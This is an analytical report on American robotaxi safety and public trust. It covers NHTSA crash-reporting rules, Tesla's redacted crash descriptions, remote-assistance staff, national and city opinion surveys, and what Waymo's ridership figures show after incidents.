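Most of what outsiders know about American robotaxi crashes comes from NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. This includes crashes in which the robotaxi hits nothing, such as when it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide.

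A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag goes off, or if a vehicle needs towing. It must report lesser crashes by the 15th of the following month, generally when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must also report some crashes with less damage, including those in which the robotaxi was the only vehicle. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

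These terms are looser than the earlier ones. In 2023, Cruise had one day to file its first report, which left out the dragging, and had to send an update after ten days. Since the amended order took effect in June 2025, a company has had to update a report only when it learns something new. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it has no duty to look for further details. The amendment also added the damage threshold and ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. Robotaxi companies must still report tow-away crashes. Consumer Reports objected that some of these crashes would disappear from the data, but the change it objected to affects driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars.

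The order runs for three years from April 2025. In 2026, NHTSA asked for three more years of official approval to collect the reports, according to the US Department of Transportation.

The public file doesn't show how much each company drives. NHTSA doesn't ask for mileage or fleet size, and it warns readers against comparing raw totals. The file gives the month of a crash but not the day. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields that would help most in determining whether the car was at fault: the software version, whether the car was inside its permitted conditions, and the written description of what happened.

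Raw totals also mislead because they include many minor collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch.

### Tesla's crash descriptions

Waymo and Zoox left their crash descriptions public. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold all of its own, arguing that competitors could learn from them and that disclosure would hurt it financially.

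That left outsiders with little more than a total. In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. Tesla's robotaxis had safety monitors on board at the time, which made the result look worse. But the total includes crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi, and outsiders could not tell how many of the 14 were of this kind.

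In May 2026 Tesla refiled its crash reports with the descriptions included. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reviewed them all. In seven, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or moving forward at 2 mph. In others the Tesla was plainly at fault, though at low speed. One drove into a metal chain, another clipped a trailer hitch and a third backed into an electricity pole. Remote employees were driving in two of the crashes. One took over a stuck car and drove it over a kerb into a fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.

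Tesla's redactions had probably made its software look worse than it was, as Electrek, a frequent critic of them, concluded. They had also hidden the remote-driving crashes, which are the more interesting finding.

Tesla seems to have kept the robotaxi descriptions public since then. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. But Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that federal records of fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems were still redacted. Those crashes involved ordinary Teslas with a human responsible for the driving, so they don't belong in a robotaxi crash rate.

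The newer numbers are still hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor through September, or about one every 83,000 miles. Fifteen of the 24 came in August and September. It mentions one injury crash among them. With only one, the true injury crash rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8 per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67. Tesla could therefore be safer than Waymo or four times as dangerous, and many more miles of data are needed to tell which.

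The same applies to Tesla's Cybercab, which had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Whether eight is a lot depends on how many miles the fleet drove.

### What companies say about remote assistance

Companies discuss remote staff less than any other part of the system. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo disclosed that some of its remote assistance staff work in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey had just sent seven companies 14 questions about such staff. All seven refused to answer the one about how often staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Markey's office.

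They did answer some of the others:

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash descriptions in NHTSA's file | Public | Public since May 2026 | Public |
| How often remote staff help | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Signal delay, one way | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | No figure | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with staff abroad. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Waymo defended the arrangement by saying that only a separate team in the United States can move a stopped car.

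Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, which fits the two crashes at 8 and 9 mph. The newsletter Motorhead has since counted five crashes under remote control. For two of them, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the report's written description, not in the field for who was driving. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

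The Senate report's concerns about delay apply more strongly to Tesla than to the other companies. The research it cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. An assistant can safely be a quarter of a second late in telling a stationary car which way to go around a lorry, and the report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make advice unsafe.

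Bad advice from remote assistants is a more serious problem. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, so at least one of those violations involved both human and software error. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but that safeguard didn't work in this case.

Markey's office argues that the cars can't be called autonomous if staff help them often. How often staff help matters less for judging Waymo's safety so far than for predicting its future safety. Its crash rate already reflects cars and staff working together, and a passenger is no less safe because someone in an office helped. If each car needs help once a month, a company can double its fleet without much strain on its staff. If each needs help every hour, a power cut or a hiring shortage could leave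 hundreds of cars waiting. Because companies won't publish how often their cars need help, regulators and cities can't tell which of these situations they face.

### How a safe fleet can have a dangerous fault

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its repeated school-bus and freeway faults, because a crash rate averages over all of a fleet's driving and a fault may affect only a tiny part of it.

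Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents over 40 days in the autumn of 2026. At 4 million miles a week, its fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in that time and had about 15 injury crashes. Even if each incursion had a one in ten chance of injuring someone, the 11 incidents would add only about one more injury crash. Waymo's advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%, a change too small to notice in the annual figures.

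The incursions caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash records. The Standing General Order covers only incidents that involve an impact. If a robotaxi passes a school bus while a child is crossing and misses the child, the incident isn't recorded. A robotaxi that blocks a traffic lane for two hours isn't recorded either, unless someone hits it or it contributes to a crash between others. Delaying an ambulance doesn't count as a crash, even if the patient dies.

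The comparison with human drivers on Waymo's safety page includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary Waymo. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles. If a stalled robotaxi makes one driver swerve into another, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it won't appear in the comparison. This rule is statistically fair to both sides, but it excludes some of the harm that a stalled car is most likely to do.

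Regulators therefore have to learn about these faults from police citations, fire crews, school districts and passengers' videos. California's new reporting rules fill part of the gap. A proper rate would, for example, divide the number of stopped school buses the cars passed, or closed lanes they entered, by the number they encountered. Waymo's cars record their surroundings in detail, so the company could probably calculate this, but neither its safety page nor NHTSA's file includes it.

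## What opinion surveys show

Few Americans think a driverless car is safer than one driven by a person, although Waymo's cars have had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey from early May, 65% of adults said a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% said a driverless car was. The question covered driverless cars in general, not just Waymo's, but many people probably still trust the safest robotaxis less than the evidence warrants.

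That doesn't mean incidents are to blame, and pollsters have rarely asked the same question shortly before and after one.

### How many Americans would ride

The largest recent surveys are one by the Pew Research Center and the Transportation Heartbeat of America. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports the first, and *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) analyses the second. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) asked specifically about taxis. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) is by JD Power, a market research company that surveys vehicle owners.

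| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | July 2025 | 1,542 adults | Likely to try a self-driving taxi such as Waymo? | 56% not very or not at all likely |
| Bishop, for Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Comfortable riding in a driverless car? | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | February and March 2026 | 8,567 adults | Comfortable riding alone in one? | 24.7% somewhat or very |
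| JD Power | April 2026 | 2,898 vehicle owners | Comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle? | Fewer than one in four |
| YouGov | 1–5 May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | Safe as a passenger in a driverless car? | 29% safe, 61% unsafe |

These results agree more closely than the headlines about them do. Pew's 7% includes only people who would be extremely or very comfortable. Adding those who would be somewhat comfortable gives 23%, close to the Transportation Heartbeat figure. So about a quarter of American adults would ride without much unease, and well over half would rather not.

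Some people refuse to ride in driverless taxis for reasons other than safety. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of people chose job losses for human drivers, the same share that chose technical malfunctions. Better crash statistics would do little to persuade people who object because of jobs.

People also trust self-driving vehicles less when more is at stake. JD Power found that 54% of vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. A single question about "driverless cars" does not measure such differences.

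### The Tempe crash and the AAA series

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

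Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later but left other companies alone, and Waymo opened its paid service near Phoenix that December. In 2019 the NTSB blamed the safety driver's inattention and also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

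AAA, the American motoring association, has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles since 2016, which makes its series the longest available:

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | – | – |
| 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2020 | – | 12% | 28% |
| 2021 (new method) | 54% | 14% | 32% |
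| 2022 | 55% | 15% | – |
| January 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | – | 9% | – |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

Fear of self-driving cars had been falling before the Tempe crash. In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers too afraid to ride in one fell from 78% in early 2017 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans*) to 63% by December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). It rose to 73% in the first week of April 2018, two to three weeks after Herzberg's death. AAA surveyed 1,014 adults by phone that week (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). If December's sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four points, so the ten-point rise was probably real.

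This is the closest any survey here comes to showing a fall in trust after a single event. But Hawkins also mentioned a second fatal crash, probably the one in Mountain View, California, on 23 March, in which a Tesla driver was using the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Fear was also still lower in April 2018 than in early 2017. If December's figure was unusually low for some other reason, part of the increase would have happened without any crash.

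Fear was still at 71% in the 2019 survey, and The Drive reported AAA's view that attitudes hadn't rebounded. This could mean that the crash had a lasting effect, or that the normal level of fear in those years was about 70% to 80%.

AAA changed its survey method in 2021 and warns against comparing later results with earlier ones, according to Valdosta Today's *Fear of self-driving cars on the rise*. The 2019 survey was by telephone, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* noted, whereas by 2023 most people answered online. The table's 2021 figure of 54% afraid, reported by The Georgia Sun (2021), therefore does not establish that public fear had faded since the Tempe crash.

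The rise in "unsure" answers suggests that the survey method may have mattered a lot. Only 4% of drivers were unsure in 2017, compared with 28% in 2020, according to AAA (2020), a fact sheet on that year's survey, and 32% in 2021. People who would have told an interviewer they were afraid may have chosen "unsure" when it was an option on a screen. The share who would trust the car barely changed between 2020 and 2021. The series therefore gives no good evidence that trust recovered after Tempe.

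### No visible drop after Cruise

The largest rise in fear of self-driving cars under AAA's newer survey method came between 2022 and January 2023, before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October. The share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55% to 68%, about twice the change that chance could easily explain.

AAA blamed the 2023 rise on crashes caused by over-reliance on "current vehicle technologies", meaning driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. Its survey suggests people may confuse these with driverless cars. Nearly one in ten drivers believed they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept, and 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. A Tesla crash can therefore reduce trust in Waymo, though the technology and the company are different.

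There is less evidence for the period after the Cruise crash. According to Kelley Blue Book, 9% of drivers would trust a self-driving car in 2024, down from 15% in 2022. That period includes both the 2023 jump in fear and the Cruise crash, so the fall can't be attributed to the crash. *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis* (Kothari, 2025) reported that by early 2025 trust had recovered to 13% and fear had fallen to 61%. That survey had 888 respondents, so the four-point recovery in trust is near the limit of what chance could produce. JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles, which runs from 0 to 100, was 37 in 2023 and 39 in 2024.

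These figures would probably have shown a large and lasting national drop, but yearly surveys could easily have missed a smaller drop or one that faded within a few months. California's regulators took away Cruise's driverless permits over the crash and its aftermath, but national opinion in 2025 was, if anything, slightly more favourable than before the crash.

AAA doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of its survey, so its series ends before Waymo's recalls and freeway ban. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, which draws on a regular survey about brands, is the closest to a before-and-after measure for 2026. It shows that people's general impression of Waymo worsened during the year, while the share who would consider using it rose. Waymo's failures may have hurt its image, but YouGov's scores don't separate their effect from that of other news.

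### A slow decline since 2018

Gallup surveys show that trust in full automation fell between 2018 and October 2025. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that the share of respondents who thought all or mostly human-driven cars would make roads safest rose from 47% to 58%, while the share who thought this of all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%. The share who would own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19%.

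*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) has better data, because the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, asked the same questions of about 2,000 drivers every summer. It first showed them a video about the levels of automation, and it counted only those who said they understood at least some of the video. Between 2019 and 2025, trust fell in cars that drive themselves under some conditions, as robotaxis do, and in cars that could drive themselves anywhere, but it rose in systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Comfort with fully automated taxis fell, while comfort with fully automated trains rose.

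So drivers weren't turning against all automation. Many own a car with lane-centring and adaptive cruise control, and they may have grown used to these features. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes may have damaged trust in higher levels of automation. That is plausible, but the foundation tested for a trend across the whole period rather than a change after any particular incident.

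The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. At first, 107 said they would be most comfortable owning a car with one of the two highest levels of automation. Five years later, 80 did. Between the two surveys, 54 drivers moved away from the highest levels and 27 moved towards them. Some of this movement is noise, since people often give a different answer when asked twice, but random changes should be about equal in both directions. The foundation warns that these drivers may not represent the country. The question was also about owning a car, not riding in a taxi.

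### San Francisco and other cities

Most respondents to national surveys have never seen a robotaxi, but San Francisco residents have lived with the cars for years, through the Cruise crash, the blocked fire engines and the power cut of December 2025.

In mid-2026 the *San Francisco Chronicle* asked 1,077 registered voters in the city about self-driving cars. According to Mass Transit, which republished the newspaper's report, 42% considered them a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Moderates favoured the cars by 54% to 10%, while progressives were slightly against them, by 30% to 25%.

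This result is favourable to robotaxis in the city that has seen most of their failures. It doesn't prove that trust recovered, because the *Chronicle* reported no earlier answers to the same question. Most residents may have been fairly relaxed about the cars all along, although the newspaper said they were once the most polarising things on the road.

Los Angeles also has Waymo's service, but its residents seem less impressed. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* surveyed 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Only 9% rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Ratings were also low for Uber and Lyft, at 12%, which is not significantly higher, and for private cars, at 27%. More residents, 23%, rated driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Women accounted for almost all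 of that difference.

The two cities' results aren't directly comparable, since someone can think robotaxis are good for San Francisco without thinking they are especially safe. Still, the results suggest that having robotaxis in a city isn't enough to make people confident in them.

Kothari reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in cities where Waymo operated were more likely to accept autonomous vehicles. Familiarity may be part of the reason, but Waymo also chooses its cities and has good reason to start where the law and the public are welcoming. People can also distrust driverless cars without a local incident. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, although robotaxi companies had only recently begun testing in London.

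Denver could provide a cleaner test than San Francisco if the Colorado Polling Institute repeats its survey after a year of service, because Denver has a baseline and San Francisco doesn't. The institute surveyed 400 likely voters in Denver on 11–15 August 2026, before Waymo opened to the public there. Axios' *Poll* reported that 58% were unlikely to ride, 32% were likely to, and 10% already had, presumably mostly in other cities. Axios described the first two figures as shares of those who hadn't ridden, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all voters surveyed. In that case, about 64% of those who hadn't ridden were unlikely to.

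### Does riding create trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of riders were at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others. Riding may make people more comfortable, but the first people to ride are also those who were already willing, which alone could produce the same gap.

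About 7% of adults in the Transportation Heartbeat survey had ridden in a robotaxi. Of those riders, 72% were comfortable with robotaxis, compared with roughly a quarter of all adults. This whole gap could exist even if riding never changed anyone's mind, provided that people who were already comfortable were about eight times as likely to take a ride. Comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults (7% × 72%) and other riders about 2%, so about 20% of comfortable adults had ridden, compared with about 2.6% of the rest.

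The eightfold difference is plausible because people choose whether to ride in a robotaxi. In the same survey, adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in one as those aged 65 or over. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have done so as those with some college education, and men were more than twice as likely as women. Younger people, men and graduates were also more comfortable with the cars.

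Other evidence also points to selection. A University of California San Diego study used a Pew survey of 4,631 adults from late 2021, when very few Americans could have taken a driverless ride. It found that people who knew more about automated vehicles and used the internet more were already more willing to ride in one (KPBS, 2026; HealthDay, 2026). Waymo's early customers were also unusually heavy users of ride-hailing (YipitData, 2026).

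In Batur and Pendyala's results, riders were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, but more than four times as likely to feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. People don't learn what sharing is like from a private Waymo trip, so riders may simply be more adventurous. However, someone who has learned to trust the car has one less thing to worry about when sharing it.

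Riding may still have an effect. An uneventful trip is evidence about how the car drives, and at least some riders probably learn from it. Batur and Pendyala correctly call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, but that does not show that experience causes comfort.

These surveys also rely on people to say whether they have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% of adults said they had, while Pew found 5% four months later. Some people may be counting a ride in a Tesla with a human at the wheel, so the "riders" in these surveys may include people who have never been in a robotaxi.

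A better study would interview the same people before and after their first ride, which none of the surveys above did. Such a study would still cover only people willing to ride. The best design would offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group and later compare everyone in both halves, including those who declined the offer. JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* surveys riders and potential riders in six cities and asks about first rides. The company sells the results to subscribers, and its published description of the study includes no results and doesn't mention repeat interviews.

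### Why the national figure stays low

Even if every rider's comfort came from riding, national opinion would barely have moved yet, because so few adults have ridden in a robotaxi. In Pew's survey, 5% of adults had ridden in one, and 40% of them were very comfortable with robotaxis, which added 2 percentage points to the national figure. Of the 93% who hadn't, 5% were very comfortable, which added about 4.7 points. The total is about 7%, which matches Pew's national figure.

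On the same assumption, each additional 1% of adults who took a ride would raise the national figure by only 0.35 percentage points. About 43% of adults would have to ride before 20% of the country was extremely or very comfortable. That share would be higher if part of the gap exists because people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride.

National polls are poor at detecting changes in riders' trust. If half of the riders who told Pew they were very comfortable lost confidence after an incident, the national figure would fall by one point, well within the margin of error.

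### Riders still want control

Experience seems to affect some attitudes much more than others. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to believe that AI-powered transport is more reliable, and to say that, as pedestrians, they would be more willing to cross ahead of a driverless car than ahead of one with a person at the wheel. But they were no less likely to want a way to take manual control if something went wrong, or to think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. About three in four adults held each of these last two views.

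The wish for manual control is probably not new. In 2020, 72% of adults told AAA they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over in an emergency, according to METRO Magazine's *Only 12% of drivers would feel safe in driverless car, report says* (2020). The question was different, so the similar figures don't prove that nothing changed, but they give no sign that the wish has faded. Robotaxi companies don't let passengers drive, and Waymo's riders accept this when they book a trip, so people can evidently rely on a system while wishing it had a control it lacks.

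People can support self-driving cars and still want more oversight of them. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported in June that Texans backed the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. YouGov found in May that 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and only 6% wanted less. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reported that residents would let Waymo test its cars only with a human behind the wheel. That article came out on 17 November, the day California's freeway ban became public, so the poll can't reflect a reaction to the ban.

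Customers who like robotaxis won't necessarily side with the companies against regulation. They may like the ride partly because they assume an agency is checking the car.

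## What ridership figures show

Waymo's ridership has kept growing despite the incidents, from 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. This growth doesn't necessarily show that riders' trust increased, because Waymo was adding cars and cities the whole time, and for much of that period more people wanted rides than it could carry.

### Waymo's rides since 2023

Waymo announces rounded ridership totals for all its cities when it chooses to. The quarterly filings with the CPUC give exact monthly counts, but they cover only California and come out a couple of months late. The table converts those monthly counts to weekly averages.

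| Date | Weekly rides, all cities | Weekly rides, California | Cars | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | 9,000 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 32,000 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 71,000 | – | – |
| Early 2025 | 200,000 | 124,000 (January) | – | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 181,000 | – | 4 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | 284,000 | 3,067 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 308,000 | – | 10 |
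| May 2026 | 500,000 | 329,000 | 3,791 | 11 |
| September 2026 | – | 357,000 | – | 13 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | – | 4,488 | 15 |

Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May* gives the 2024 totals. The total for early 2025 comes from Sacra, an investment research firm, and the April 2025 figure comes from Voronoi. The December figure is from an investor's letter described in The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis Break Through Rider Resistance as Operators Vie for Dominance*, and the March figure is from Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. For California, *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* reproduces the CPUC's earliest counts, and Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the filings, continues them to June 2026. The fleet sizes come from recall filings, so they probably include some cars that carried no passengers.

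Waymo's totals are best read as minimums. In February 2026 the company claimed "more than 400,000" rides a week (Waymo, 2026), which was less than the investor's figure for December. Ridership probably hadn't fallen, since California's weekly average rose by 7% over those two months.

### Rides per car

Sacra put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars in early November 2026. At 500,000 rides a week, that is 125 rides per car per week, or about 18 a day. If enough customers are waiting, another 1,000 cars would add 125,000 weekly rides without anyone trusting the cars more.

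Rides per car are therefore a better guide to demand than total rides, though still a rough one. In December 2025, 450,000 weekly rides across 3,067 cars came to 147 per car. In November 2026, 500,000 weekly rides across 4,488 cars came to 111 per car. That looks like a fall of a quarter, but the November total was given as "over 500,000" and could be considerably higher. Waymo would have needed about 658,000 weekly rides in November to match December's rate.

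New cities also lower the average number of rides per car. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. Service in a new city usually starts with a small area and a limited group of customers, so the cars may sit idle for much of the day even if residents are willing to ride in them.

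### The months around each incident

For most of the incidents, California's monthly counts are detailed enough to check for a drop in ridership afterward. The table includes June 2025, which shows what an interruption unrelated to the cars' driving looks like. Waymo suspended service that month because of protests and vandalism in Los Angeles and San Francisco, as Donnelly noted.

| Event | Weekly rides before | During or just after | Later |
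|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, 2 October 2023 | 9,000 (September) | 12,800 (October), 13,300 (November) | 16,400 (December) |
| Protests, June 2025 | 198,000 (May) | 136,000 (June) | 199,000 (August) |
| San Francisco power cut, 20 December 2025 | 297,000 (November) | 284,000 (December) | 299,000 (January) |
| Freeway pause from 19 May 2026 | 330,000 (April) | 315,000 (June), 288,000 (July and August) | 357,000 (September) |

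Waymo gained riders after the Cruise crash. Growth slowed to 4% in November 2023, then jumped to 23% in December. A brief drop in riders' trust could explain that pattern, but so could Waymo adding few cars in November. Waymo didn't open its service to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024, so until then it could replace customers who lost trust by admitting new ones. Some of Cruise's customers probably switched to Waymo too. Cruise reported zero trips for November, according to Our World in Data, but that figure doesn't measure its riders' trust because the DMV had suspended its permits.

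After the power cut, December's weekly average was about 4% below November's, a shortfall of about 59,000 rides, or roughly a day and a half of Waymo's service in the state. The interruption itself caused part of this, but nobody outside the company can say how much. At a CPUC conference in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). January's average was above November's, so any loss of riders was either brief or small enough for new customers to offset.

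Growth in California's weekly robotaxi rides slowed sharply in the winter of 2025–26, from 49% between August and November to 4% between November and March. The slowdown began around the time of the school-bus recall and the power cut, so a loss of trust may have contributed. But Waymo also expanded from five cities to ten that winter, and the cars it sent to Texas and Florida were unavailable for rides in California.

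Ridership fell most clearly after Waymo paused freeway service. By July and August, weekly rides were 13% below April's level. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo began returning to freeways at the end of July and that rides rose 24% to a record in September. The simplest explanation is that the service got worse and then improved. A trip across Los Angeles takes much longer on surface streets, so a customer could switch to Uber without any new doubts about Waymo's safety.

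The length of the lost rides supports this. Between April and June, Waymo's daily rides in California fell by about 2,200 and its daily passenger-carrying miles by about 11,300, or about 5 miles for each lost ride. The average ride was 3.9 miles, so the lost rides seem to have been longer than usual, as freeway rides would be. This is only suggestive, because some people who still rode will have taken a different route.

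September's recovery had other causes as well. On 14 August the CPUC approved a wider service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Hubbard noted that the average ride was longer in the third quarter than in May, even though freeways were closed to Waymo for part of the quarter, and suggested that the larger area and airport trips had contributed. Because service improved and expanded at the same time, the recovery is not proof that trust returned.

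It is too early to see what the November ban did, because the CPUC's published counts stop at September. Popa reported that Waymo said on 17 November it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. The pause could still hurt Waymo's business. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) listed the areas with freeway rides as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By Bloomberg's estimates, those five areas have more than four-fifths of Waymo's cars.

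Even the next CPUC filing will be hard to interpret, because a fall in November's rides could come from the ban, the publicity or storms. Storms interrupted Bay Area service from 23 to 25 November, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site.

### Has growth stopped?

The weekly ride count that Waymo publishes has stopped rising. *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026 and was still citing that figure in early December. FutureSearch noted that Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its July or October results, as a company might if the number had become disappointing.

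The actual number of Waymo rides has almost certainly grown. California averaged 308,000 a week in March and 330,000 in April, so when Waymo announced 500,000 a week nationwide, the rest of the country accounted for roughly 170,000 to 190,000. By September, California had reached 357,000. Unless ridership elsewhere shrank while Waymo was opening new cities, the national total that month was at least 530,000 to 550,000. FutureSearch put it between 550,000 and 700,000 in November, partly because Waymo's weekly mileage had risen from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million.

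That is still far slower than in 2025. Waymo's co-chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was aiming for a million weekly rides by the end of 2026 (*Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo will miss that target by a wide margin.

Regulation explains some of the slowdown. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that a late CPUC decision was holding up Waymo's expansion in the state. Until the decision came, Waymo also couldn't charge California passengers for rides in its Ojai vehicles, so those rides wouldn't have counted towards a total of paid rides.

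But demand may also have weakened. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%, and 47.9% of all miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1%. If only a shortage of cars had limited ridership, the cars should have been busier. Hubbard also suggested that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or spreading its cars less efficiently while freeways were only partly open. The quarterly figures don't separate a slack July from a record September.

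The same filings contain part of an answer that Waymo had refused to give Senator Markey. Remote assistance staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in the quarter, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so driving without passengers also takes up staff time.

### Zoox, Tesla and Baidu

Other companies' figures are even weaker evidence of trust. Zoox's trips in California grew from 5,476 in January 2026 to 13,386 in June, according to Platform Aeronaut. The June total is about 3,100 a week, or 1% of Waymo's total in the state. The rides appear to have been free, because Waymo still had California's only paid robotaxi service in August, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. People need less confidence in a robotaxi to try a free ride than to pay for one.

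The firmest numbers on Tesla are for cars rather than rides. Faisal reported that Tesla had recently overtaken Waymo in the number of robotaxis registered in Texas, but registrations can't be converted into rides because a registered car may go unused.

Baidu's ridership can't show how the Wuhan outage affected public trust either, because public rides there stopped for four months and the permit freeze reportedly limited the company's growth elsewhere in China.

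### Price and waiting time

In summer 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a typical Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, according to The Daily Upside. Contrary Research reported that at busy times in June 2025, customers were willing to pay over $10 more. So most of these riders probably weren't overlooking safety worries to save money. Neither comparison shows why they chose Waymo, though some may have wanted privacy, a smoother ride or the novelty.

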